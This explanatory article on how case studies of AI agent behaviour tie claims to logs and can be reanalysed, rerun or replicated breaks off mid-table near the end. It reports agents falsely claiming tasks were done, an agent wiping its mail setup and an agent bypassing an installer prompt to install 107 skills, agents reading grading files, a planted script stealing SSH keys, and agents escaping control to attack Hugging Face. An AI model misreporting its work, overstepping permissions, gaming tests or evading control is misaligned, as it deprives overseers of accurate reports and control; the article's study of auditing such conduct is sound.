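# Linking claims to evidence and making case studies of AI agent behaviour reproducible

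## What an agent case study claims and what it rests on

A case study of AI agent behaviour describes, as a sequence of events, what particular AI agents did in a particular setting. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps. It reads a file, runs a command or sends an email, looks at the result, and chooses what to do next. Researchers, evaluators and AI companies write case studies mostly when an agent has done something its users did not want, such as deleting a mail account, following a stranger's orders or reporting a job as finished when it was not. Readers use these case studies to decide how much access to give an agent, or how far to trust the company that made it. They did not see the events, so how much they can check depends on which records survive and how closely the author tied the story to them.

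### A short run and its log

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and messages. When the model's output contains a request to run a command, the harness runs the command and feeds the result back to the model. Each request, together with its result, is a tool call. Many authors call this software a scaffold, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" only for the outer layer that hosts the agent and grades its work.

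A log is any record made while an agent runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) includes in this the instructions, the model's responses, the tool calls and their results, along with details such as timestamps and error codes. A transcript is the log of one run, in order. Here is an invented transcript from an agent that tidies a small firm's invoices.

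| Line | Time | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Instruction | Delete the duplicate invoices in folder "2025". Compare the contents before deleting anything. |
| 2 | 09:14:06 | Tool call | List files with sizes. Result: 212 files, 19 of them the same size as an earlier file. |
| 3 | 09:14:11 | Written reasoning | Same size, so very likely duplicates. Comparing the contents would take a while. |
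| 4 | 09:14:13 | Tool call | Delete the 19 files. Result: 19 deleted. |
| 5 | 09:14:15 | Tool call | Count the files. Result: 193. |
| 6 | 09:14:19 | Final message | Compared the contents and removed 19 duplicates. 193 invoices remain. |

Line 3 is written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Real transcripts contain the same kinds of entry but can run to thousands of steps. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source agent software OpenClaw, ranks session transcripts as the richest single source for investigators because they contain the reasoning and tool calls as well as the messages.

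A case study of the invoice run might claim that the agent reported comparing the files but had not compared them. Line 6 contains the report. The evidence that the agent did not compare the files is that none of the three tool calls opens one. This supports the claim only if the log records all the agent's inputs and outputs, which is how *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an activity log. Claiming that the agent lied to save time would require much more evidence than line 3.

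### How this differs from a benchmark score

A benchmark gives agents a fixed set of tasks, grades the results and reports the share that passed. Suppose the 19 deleted files really were duplicates. A grader that inspects the folder afterwards would pass the run, and the false statement in line 6 would leave no mark on the score. Kirgis and colleagues give a case from the other end of the scale: a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code both score zero. (They go on to argue that nobody should trust agent scores without reading the logs behind them.)

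The case study preserves the order of events and the detail, but it lacks most of what makes a benchmark useful for comparison, namely that every model faces the same tasks, that readers know how many attempts there were, and that someone wrote the grading rule before seeing the results. An author chose the invoice run because of line 6, rather than drawing it at random.

### Who writes case studies, and what they choose

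University groups set up agents and observe them. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks probing six agents with email, chat and command-line access, and wrote up eleven cases. Other studies follow a single incident. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) traces how one agent came to install 107 unauthorised software components. Independent evaluators also collect cases while testing models for dangerous behaviour. One of them, METR, keeps a public list of 44, titled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

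Developers also report on their own agents. OpenAI issued its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It issued four more a month later. OpenAI rated two of those incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Occasionally, several organisations report on the same incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and two outside research firms published technical reports on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

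METR is unusually open about how it compiled its list of 44 incidents. Eighteen come from METR's own tests. Its staff had found more than 100 solutions that they judged to be cheating, and kept the ones they found most interesting after a quick, ad hoc review. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (the reports a developer publishes alongside a model) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. So for more than half the list, a developer chose what to publish and METR then chose from that. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Such a list shows what agents have done, but the mix of incidents and the severity of the typical one partly reflect what people noticed and found interesting.

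How a case is retold matters as much as which cases are selected. In the first case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. The researcher then pressed Ash to delete the email, which it had no tool to do. According to the summary that opens the case, Ash disabled "its local email client" to protect the secret. The discussion describes the same event as "blowing up its own mail server". The event is milder in the detailed account between them, where Ash wiped its local mail set-up but left the mailbox at the email provider untouched, and the researcher had asked for the reset and approved it twice beforehand. Only the detailed account mentions that Ash claimed the secret was gone while the email was still in the mailbox. Someone who read only the summary would not learn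 about this false claim or the researcher's approval.

A careful reader can correct a misleading summary of an agent's behaviour if the fuller account is published with it, but often it is not. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) re-examines a famous story about OpenAI's GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker through the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps programs out of websites) and pretended to be blind. In fact, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing because the model could not. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also nudged the model towards the lie.

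### "It happened once" and "it happens in 5% of runs"

An existence claim is that something happened at least once under stated conditions, while a rate claim is that it happens in some share of runs. The two need different evidence and can be wrong for different reasons.

One authentic record, correctly read, is enough to establish an existence claim, which says that a behaviour occurred at least once. Later runs without the behaviour don't refute the claim; only a fault in the record or in the reading can. A rate claim needs a denominator (how many runs, and how the author obtained them) and a rule for what counts as the behaviour. The rule is easy to get wrong. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study of models that cheat at chess, in which OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. The study's definition of a hack also included moves that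 were merely unexpected, which may just be bad moves.

The invoice run shows that the agent can make a false report, but it provides almost no evidence of how often that happens. With one false report in one run, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2.5% to 100%. If the firm had run the agent twenty times and seen one false report, the best estimate would be 5%, and the interval would still be 0.1% to 25%.

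Even a large collection of incidents may not show how often a behaviour occurs. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend. That is 0.38% of the transcripts, but it can't be read as a share of agent runs, because the posts were selected by search terms and people post what surprises them. The paper uses individual incidents, read by hand, as proof that a behaviour exists outside the laboratory, and uses the totals to follow how reports change over time.

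Summerfield and colleagues draw their warning from research on apes. In the 1960s and 1970s a chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned some sign language, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Washoe did make those signs, but to show that she could combine signs into new meanings, her trainers also needed to know how often she produced pairs that meant nothing. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented and counted every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues propose a modest remedy for AI research, which is to report how often the behaviour occurred, and in what circumstances, next to the striking example.

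### The argument from a single counterexample

Shapira and colleagues defend their method with an argument from security testing. One concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes a lot of evidence, because that claim covers everything an attacker might try. They say they aimed to establish that critical vulnerabilities exist under realistic conditions, not to estimate failure rates.

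This reasoning is logically sound. "The agent does not give its owner's mail to strangers" is a universal statement, so one counterexample refutes it, and in one of their cases an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. The approach also suits the purpose, because an attacker looks for weak spots rather than average behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues, writing about measurement, reach a similar view that a safety analysis of a rare and serious event, such as a coding agent deleting a database, may need only a small number of verified incidents.

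Readers tend to draw broader conclusions than the argument supports. It does not establish how frequently the behaviours occur, as the authors acknowledge, although their introduction wrongly implies a rate by saying that agents "often" behave as if they had completed a request that they had not. It also does not support ranking the models, because the four agents on Kimi K2.5 and the two on Claude Opus 4.6 ran on separate servers and were probed by different people. It provides little evidence about what agents do when nobody is trying to break them.

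A case study of an agent failure covers only the set-up in which the failure happened. In the web edition of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. The risk they describe is therefore in a different system from the one run by someone who follows those recommendations.

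The harder dispute is over whether one event shows a vulnerability. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern would show which. A single case does seem enough to establish some harms, since Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail set-up by hand whether or not Ash would ever repeat the action. But "vulnerability" usually means that somebody could make the event happen again, and on this point the comparison with security testing is weaker than it looks. In conventional software, the input that triggered a flaw will usually trigger it again, whereas a language model can respond differently to identical input. A single transcript therefore proves that the event happened, but not that it can be repeated.

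### Reanalysis, rerun and replication

The question of whether a finding "reproduces" is therefore ambiguous, and the standard vocabulary does not help much. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting them from newly collected data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, so the meaning of either word in a computing paper can depend on when the paper was published. For agents, it is clearer to name three activities.

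- **Reanalysis** means reaching a report's findings again from the same logs.
- **A rerun** means running the same agent set-up again to see whether the behaviour recurs.
- **Replication** means testing the finding with other models, harnesses or settings.

In much of computational science the first two are nearly the same, because running the same code on the same data should return the same numbers. They differ for agents, because the log is the data and running the agent again produces new data.

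In the invoice case, a second reader gets the transcript, looks for a tool call that opens a file and finds none, so the reanalysis succeeds. The firm then restores the folder and runs the same model in the same harness with the same instruction ten more times. The agent compares the files properly each time, so the rerun fails to reproduce the behaviour. The original finding still stands as an existence claim. The broader claim that "this agent skips its checks" has lost support, though less than one might think, because if the true rate were 5%, ten reruns would show nothing about 60% of the time. At that rate, it would take 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

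A rerun can also appear to succeed when reanalysis fails. Suppose the author had made twenty runs and reported that the agent falsely claimed to have made a comparison in six. The same author then counts six again in a fresh batch of twenty. But a second reader of the first twenty logs finds only three. In the other three, the final message reads "checked the files", which the author took to mean "compared the contents" and the second reader did not. The rerun hid this disagreement because the author applied the same loose rule to both batches. Experienced analysts disagree over shared data more than outsiders expect. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) describes a project in which 29 teams tested one dataset for racial bias in football referees' red cards, and 20 found a statistically significant effect while nine did not.

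Replication can fail even when the other two succeed. For example, the false report may never appear if the model runs in a harness with a built-in duplicate finder that compares contents automatically. The finding was still real and repeatable, but only for one combination of model and harness.

With commercial models, the rerun is often the first of the three to become impossible, because the provider changes or withdraws the model. Anyone who repeats the study is then testing a somewhat different system, whether they know it or not. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) concludes that such repeats fit neither of the ACM's definitions, partly for this reason and partly because authors leave incomplete materials. Reanalysis is still possible after the model is gone, provided someone has kept the logs.

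## Recording what the agent did

Several systems can keep logs while an agent runs, each covering a different part of the run. The harness records messages and tool calls, the operating system can record every file that a program opens, and a mail provider keeps its own copy of the mailbox. An author usually can't recover what wasn't recorded, so logging choices made before the run limit what a case study can prove.

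### Messages and written reasoning

The conversation proves what people asked for and what the agent answered, but it doesn't prove what the agent did, as the invoice run showed. The agent's written reasoning doesn't prove what it did either, and is harder to get. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that logging tools record reasoning and permissions less consistently than inputs and outputs.

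An author who exports only the chat channel gets even less. OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to look for work. If the agent replies that nothing needs attention, OpenClaw suppresses the reply, as Shapira and colleagues explain. The channel can therefore be missing up to 48 turns a day.

### The email that was still there

The case of Ash, the agent that wiped its mail set-up to delete a secret, shows how far an agent's report can differ from the outcome. Ash reported that the email was gone, but its owner checked the mailbox on the website of Proton, the mail provider, and found the email still there. The wipe had also cut off Ash's own access to the mail, so it could no longer check in its usual way.

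The next day Ash posted an account of the episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents, including the phrase "Nuclear options work". Ash's message and post seemed to confirm each other, but both came from the same mistaken agent. The tool calls could show that Ash wiped the local set-up, but somebody had to check the mailbox to learn whether the email survived.

Such mismatches are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps whose databases show whether a task succeeded. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, the agent claimed success in 75.8% of failures. Written reasoning did not prevent this. In another test, the highest rate, 79%, came from a reasoning model that used its reasoning to argue that the task was complete instead of checking.

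An agent's report can also cover most of the work accurately but be wrong about whether the task is finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's fork. The log of the tests and the push would support most of the report, but only the pull request itself shows that the job was unfinished.

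### Tool calls and results

A logged tool call proves that the model requested an action, and the logged result proves what came back. It helps to log them separately, as in the format from *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which records a call and its result as two events with the same identifier. A call that never finished then still appears in the log, without a result.

The result in the log may be shorter than what the tool produced. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied an agent that looks for faults in Linux systems. Their harness cut long tool results at a fixed length, which damaged 3,827 of 11,189 results before the model received them. Because the harness always removed the end of a result, one list of data reached the model in only 4.7% of the affected calls they examined, while another list in the same results reached it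 in 99.3%. A reader with only the full tool output might conclude that the agent had ignored the missing data, and a reader with only the delivered text would not know that the data existed. Sehgal and colleagues could find the problem because their transcripts stored both versions.

Logs can omit tool calls that the model made. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing calls. Everything in those logs was accurate, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had separately recorded the traffic between the harness and the model.

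### System calls

Programs use system calls to the operating system to open files, start other programs and connect to servers. A log of these calls shows what happened inside a command that takes up one line in the transcript.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a recorder of this kind. The recorder runs the agent in a small virtual machine, starts recording once the set-up is complete, and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. To compare runs, it reduces each log to the commands the agent ran, the files it read or wrote, and the servers it contacted, with a count for each. This step doesn't use a language model, so the same log always gives the same summary.

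In one of their examples, someone has tampered with the instructions of an agent that checks citations so that it runs a script called "sync_cache.sh". The transcript contains one command, which finished without an error. The system calls show a program opening the user's private SSH key (a login credential) and then connecting to an unknown server.

The recorder also reveals behaviour that tests miss. Bühler and colleagues ran three models three times each on 77 tasks and kept the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers read the summaries and flagged a combination if at least one of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the shares below are shares of combinations, not of runs.

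| What the agent did, although every test passed | Combinations out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Something unrelated to the task | 16 (18.2%) |
| Reached the result without guidance that the developers had supplied | 15 (17.0%) |
| Read the files that grade the task (part of the 16) | 6 |
| Ran the benchmark's own solution script (part of the 15) | 2 |

The last two rows matter most, because a pass means little if the agent has read the tests or run the model answer. The 18.2% is less clear-cut, because it includes an agent that tried a web search while checking whether citations were real, which many people would consider part of the job.

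Bühler and colleagues also tested fixed rules that raise an alert when, for example, a program reads a private key. They planted attacks in 25 runs. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of them, and the rules flagged 14 of those 18, with no false alarms in the 32 runs where no attack took place. The four misses were all the same attack, which added a malicious address to a project's settings. The change was inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write, and it would do harm only if the agent later uploaded something. Recording did not slow the agents down significantly, but with ten runs per condition, only a large slowdown would have shown up.

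System calls are also an incomplete record. They show that the agent contacted a mail server but not what the server did with the request. They give little indication of the agent's purpose, so Bühler and colleagues went back to the transcript whenever the intent of a run was unclear.

### File snapshots and outside services

A snapshot is a copy of a file or folder at one moment. Two snapshots prove that the contents changed between them and show exactly how. They do not show who made the change, or anything that appeared and disappeared in between.

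Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) contains 707 edits to text files from 335 agent sessions. In one case, an attacker hijacked Ash's identity, and the name in Ash's memory file changed to "Amber". The dashboard has three full versions of that file, one from a week before the attack and two from during it, ten minutes apart. The name in the last version is still "Amber". Ash got its name back in a separate session, but the dashboard has no new version of the file from that session. Anyone relying on the three versions would conclude that the hijack had never ended.

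When an agent acts on an outside service, the best evidence of the outcome is the state of that service, such as the mailbox or the pull request. It can prove what the state was when somebody checked, but not which actions produced it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) found that in three sets of recorded sessions with about 1,000 actions each, between 38% and 41% of the actions left no trace in the end state, because a later action had overwritten or undone them. The share would probably be lower in ordinary work, since Theodoro chose tasks in which later requests correct or reverse earlier ones.

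### Common gaps

These layers are hard to combine without timestamps, because the author cannot tell which system call belongs to which line of the transcript. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that collections of replayed runs lack timestamps and approvals.

Shortened context is harder to spot. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The same paper warns that compaction can drop the user's constraints and the identifiers of files or records. So even if an instruction appears at the top of a transcript, the model may no longer have had it hundreds of steps later. The paper recommends recording what each compaction kept and dropped, and including a pointer to the full transcript.

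Restarts lose records even without any tampering. Theodoro's test system, which used default settings throughout, sent log entries to storage through relay programs. When a relay was down for too long, the sender stopped trying to deliver a batch of entries, and another relay skipped whatever had arrived while it was off. Overload can also lose records. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes OPA, a widely used policy checker that drops its oldest log entries when its buffer is full, and a commercial gateway whose first audit queue silently lost data in live use.

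Failed attempts often go unrecorded too. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, a reader cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

### What a hash chain can detect

Companies often offer tamper-evident logs to answer doubts about their records. Most of these logs use hashes. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash-chained log, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later edits or deletes entry 3, the hash stored in entry 4 no longer matches the entry before it.

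Someone who controls the whole log can still change line 3 and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will look valid. To prevent this, another party has to hold a copy of a recent hash, known as a checkpoint.

Even a chain with a checkpoint reveals only changes to what the log once contained. As Theodoro puts it, "a line never written leaves no gap in a chain". This is true whether a relay lost the entry or the agent suppressed it, as agents have sometimes done. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding harness and making the harness write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

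Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered logs. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs, one model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

A second, independent log worked far better. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, along with every process and file change, where the harness could not interfere. Comparing this record with the harness's log revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In another test, they had the harness change a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The record of model traffic then contained the same false result. The process record still had the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes,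 which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

### When a claim about logging can be checked

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out what a claim needs before anyone can check it. A claim is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
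- the actions and the period that it covers
- the records required, which must be obtainable, and who writes them
- the rule for deciding the result

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails on all four. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show one violation. It is supported if they show that the log captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

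Zhao proves that a clean log from the agent's own operator can never justify the verdict "supported". The same log could come from a month in which the agent did only what the log shows, or from one in which it also took a forbidden action that it did not log. No rule based only on the log can distinguish the two.

Zhao applies the method to six claims that companies commonly make.

| Claim | What would settle it | What stays open |
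|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Versions of the model, tools and controls in the run log match those in force | Whether the documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | Actions that bypassed every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | A separate authorisation server holds a prior approval that covers the action and its details | What the person understood |
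| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, checked against the records for the two claims above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | An outside checkpoint for later edits, and an independent record for completeness | Events that no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent detects excessive permissions | A named version, a repeatable run, and a comparison with a trivial method on each data source | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

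The second claim requires matching the log and the independent record in both directions. Checking each logged action against the record tests whether it happened, and checking each action in the record against the log tests whether the log includes everything that happened.

Suppose the invoice agent also emails payment reminders. For March, its log lists 40 emails, and the firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, lists 40 deliveries. The totals agree, but only 37 message identifiers appear in both lists.

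| | Emails | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In both | 37 | Sent and logged |
| Only in the agent's log | 3 | The gateway rejected the addresses, and the harness did not log the error |
| Only in the gateway's log | 2 | A script that the agent had started kept sending while the harness restarted |
| Only in the gateway's log | 1 | Sent from an account that the agent shares with the bookkeeper |

The two emails from the restart contradict the claim that every external email is logged. The email from the shared account can't count for or against the claim until another record shows who sent it. The firm can accurately say that its log contains 37 of the 39 or 40 emails that the agent sent through the gateway in March. The firm has also learned that three customers never received a reminder.

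Without the shared identifier, the firm would have to match emails by recipient and text, and could easily confuse two identical reminders to one customer. Theodoro found that matching records by what an action did, instead of by an exact identifier, badly distorted estimates of how many actions were missing.

Those estimates address the remaining problem of actions that no log contains. Theodoro uses capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Say one log has 80 actions, a second has 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 60% of the actions in the first. If it also contains 60% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two logs together cover 92, so about eight are in neither.

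The calculation works only if an action missing from one log is no more likely to be missing from the other. Theodoro's main live test repeatedly shut down the relays for two logs at the same moment. The range calculated from those two logs alone included the true total in 10 of 277 runs. Adding the end state of the system, which did not depend on the relays, raised this to 269. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records.) The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, the success rate fell to about 19% when the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the end state could not show, but the results looked almost as precise as before.

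### What an incident report should include

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* separates what belongs in a report from what developers and the companies running the agent should keep for investigators, because full logs can contain private or commercially sensitive material.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with timestamps and identifiers |
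| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and non-sensitive settings such as temperature (which controls randomness) and random seeds | Internal documentation and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do and reach, instructions, access requirements, and the user data it collects | Attempted actions, information returned, errors and their causes, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

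The last cell would have settled the question in Ash's case, since the email was still in the mail service afterwards. Researchers can easily forget to record this state, because the harness does not do so automatically, and the service may soon change.

Deciding how long to keep these records means balancing privacy and cost against the needs of an investigation. The paper suggests keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs further study. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic's default was 30 days, and some approved customers could have nothing stored. *No Decision Without a Record* says the EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, though Zhao notes that the Act's logging requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI's late discovery of its two "critical" incidents shows that 30 days can be too short.

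## Linking each claim to a place in the record

An evidence link points from a sentence in a report to the exact place in a log that supports it. In the invoice run, "the agent deleted 19 files" would link to line 4. A reader can check a six-line transcript without links, but agents that run for weeks leave far more text than a reader will search to check one sentence.

### Links from phrases to messages

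The web edition of *Agents of Chaos* links individual phrases to individual messages, which suits a study that took place mostly in conversation. Shapira and colleagues gave each of the six agents an owner and a virtual machine with unrestricted use of the command line. The agents could also edit the files that held their own instructions and memories. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one Discord server, and Doug and Mira shared another. The agents first emailed lab members to introduce themselves. After that, the twenty researchers had no fixed list of tasks and tried whatever they thought might break the agents. Because people prompted most of what the agents did, readers can use the messages to locate most events.

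The web edition has eleven main cases and five in which an attack failed. A bar called "View raw logs" at the top of each case opens the relevant records. For Ash's case, these are the Discord channel from 2 to 7 February and Ash's session transcript from 7 February, the day Ash wiped its mail set-up. In the text, small speech bubbles mark phrases that link to a message, such as "Email account RESET completed".

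Links to both the message and the channel log are useful. The message proves that Ash reported a reset, but a reader who sees only that message won't learn that the researcher had approved the reset twice. The channel log contains the approvals, though finding them takes longer.

A case study can also leave its most important claim without a link. In Ash's case, three phrases have links, and all three concern things that Ash wrote or revealed, but the claim that the email was still in the Proton mailbox has none. A dated screenshot of the mailbox would have filled the gap.

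Adding links by hand is slow, so Shapira and colleagues used a coding agent, Claude Code. Chris Wendler, a co-author, gave it the source text of the paper and the session logs of five of the six agents. He directed it step by step for about eight hours while it compared the two and inserted the links. Two of the agents under study, Doug and Mira, had prepared redacted copies of their own logs with little help from their owner. Bau Lab's *Suggestions* lists errors that the comparison exposed. A model makes it practical to link individual phrases, but it may pick a message that merely resembles the claim, so an author still has to open every link.

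The links are commands in the paper's source text, so an author who edits a sentence sees its evidence beside it. The commands do nothing in the PDF, but a script turns them into clickable marks on the website, as Shapira and colleagues explain in their instructions for building the site.

The same script rebuilds the web report whenever someone changes the paper, so the text a reader cites may differ a month later. For example, the set-up section of the February paper lacks the web edition's acknowledgement about OpenClaw's security recommendations. In February, Shapira and colleagues also described both the agents' half-hourly wake-ups and their scheduled jobs as buggy, whereas the web edition mentions failures only in the scheduled jobs. Anyone who cites the study needs to say which version they read.

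### A table of claims and evidence

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* collects its evidence in a table instead. The paper, by Diego Cuadros and Abdoul-Aziz Maiga, describes an incident in a six-agent system Cuadros had built for a research lab at the University of Cincinnati. The main agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a developer tool. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, objected that nobody had examined the security risks. Cuadros agreed to wait. The second agent then told the main agent to "stand down", and the main agent acknowledged the instruction.

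Six hours later, Cuadros forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked the main agent for its insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the solution to the day's technical problems. Cuadros replied "Continué", meaning "keep talking", and the agent started installing. The tool came with skills, which are folders of instructions that teach an agent to do particular tasks. The shell log, which lists the commands that the agent ran, gives this sequence:

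| Minutes after the thread arrived | What the agent tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Install the skills | Stopped at a confirmation question |
| 4 | Install them with the question switched off | 107 skills installed, and the registry of skills overwritten |
| 6 | Log the tool in | Failed because the program was missing |
| 7 | Install the program for the whole machine | Succeeded |
| 9 | Log the tool in again | Failed because it needed Google's cloud software |
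| 10 | Install that software as administrator | Blocked |

Cuadros noticed and told the agent to stop at minute 12.

An appendix lists fifteen claims from the paper. For each one, it gives the section that makes the claim, the main evidence and the type of source. Four of the rows, shortened, are:

| Claim | Main evidence | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempted an administrator command | Shell log: the command, and "permission denied" | System log |
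| "Continué" meant "keep talking" | Chat log, and how Cuadros usually speaks | System log and context |
| The thread had six persuasive properties | The thread, analysed afterwards | Later content analysis |
| No installation policy existed | A review of all the configuration files | Configuration files |

The last column separates what the logs recorded from what the authors concluded. A reader who doubts the six persuasive properties can reject that row and still accept that the agent tried to run the administrator command. The table also labels the agent's later account of its own behaviour as retrospective.

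The separation isn't complete. The row about "Continué" combines a quotation with an interpretation, which should be in separate rows. The chat log proves that Cuadros wrote the word, but its meaning rests mainly on the testimony of Cuadros, who is also an author of the paper. Another row cites only system logs for the claim that the agent bypassed an "interactive safety prompt". The logs support this claim except for the word "safety", since the paper itself explains that the confirmation question was a routine feature of the installer and not an AI safety mechanism.

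Cuadros and Maiga intend the table to cover every substantive claim, but at least two are missing. One is that the agent went from analysis to an attempted administrator command in twelve minutes. The other is that nothing comparable had happened in about two weeks of earlier operation. Besides checking the existing rows, an author has to go through the report sentence by sentence and look for missing ones.

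Most of the pointers are also coarse, naming a log but no position in it. The exception is the row on the agent's behavioural guidelines, which gives line numbers in a configuration file.

### Line numbers in a fixed version

Line numbers are precise, but they shift when somebody edits the file. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) avoids this by tying each line number to a fixed version of the code. The researchers examined twelve open-source projects for building AI companions and assistants to learn what the agents store about users and when they send unprompted messages. They read the code without running it, so their links show how the software is set up, not what any agent did. Line numbers in logs can be tied to a fixed version in the same way.

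Each piece of evidence has an identifier. In R02-M, for example, R02 is the second project, an add-on called dylan-heartbeat, and M means that the record is about memory. Readers can look up R02-M in an appendix, which summarizes the evidence, lists the files and line ranges that support it, and notes its limits. Another table gives the commit for each project. A commit is a saved version of the code, with an identifier computed from its contents. Because those contents don't change, readers can still find the text cited at line 424 of a file after later edits have moved or replaced it.

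The identifier refers to a record, not a passage in the paper, so several passages can use it. A claim about what the add-on does while the user is away can cite the memory record without repeating the evidence. Feng and colleagues made 60 records, five for each project, and the appendix contains the 36 that support their main findings.

They also label each source as code, a prompt, documentation and so on, which matters because similar sentences can rest on very different evidence. Code stops a companion called N.E.K.O from contacting users after they say goodbye. An assistant called GAIA is supposed to end a mistaken background run without notifying the user, but this relies only on a prompt, which the model may not follow.

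Precise links also make a model's work easier to check. In a pilot on three projects, OpenAI's Codex drafted the records, and two researchers independently compared each draft with the lines it cited. They wrote the records for the other nine projects without AI drafts.

### Interpretations that the evidence excludes

A correct link doesn't prevent readers from drawing too much from a claim. To address this, Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, adds a column for the interpretation that the evidence does not support. The paper describes Praxa, a harness that distinguishes between an action that a model has proposed and one whose effect somebody has verified. Creadore recommends that every paper on an agent system include a table of this kind alongside its overall scores. These are three of Praxa's rows, shortened:

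| Claim | Supporting evidence | Excluded interpretation |
|---|---|---|
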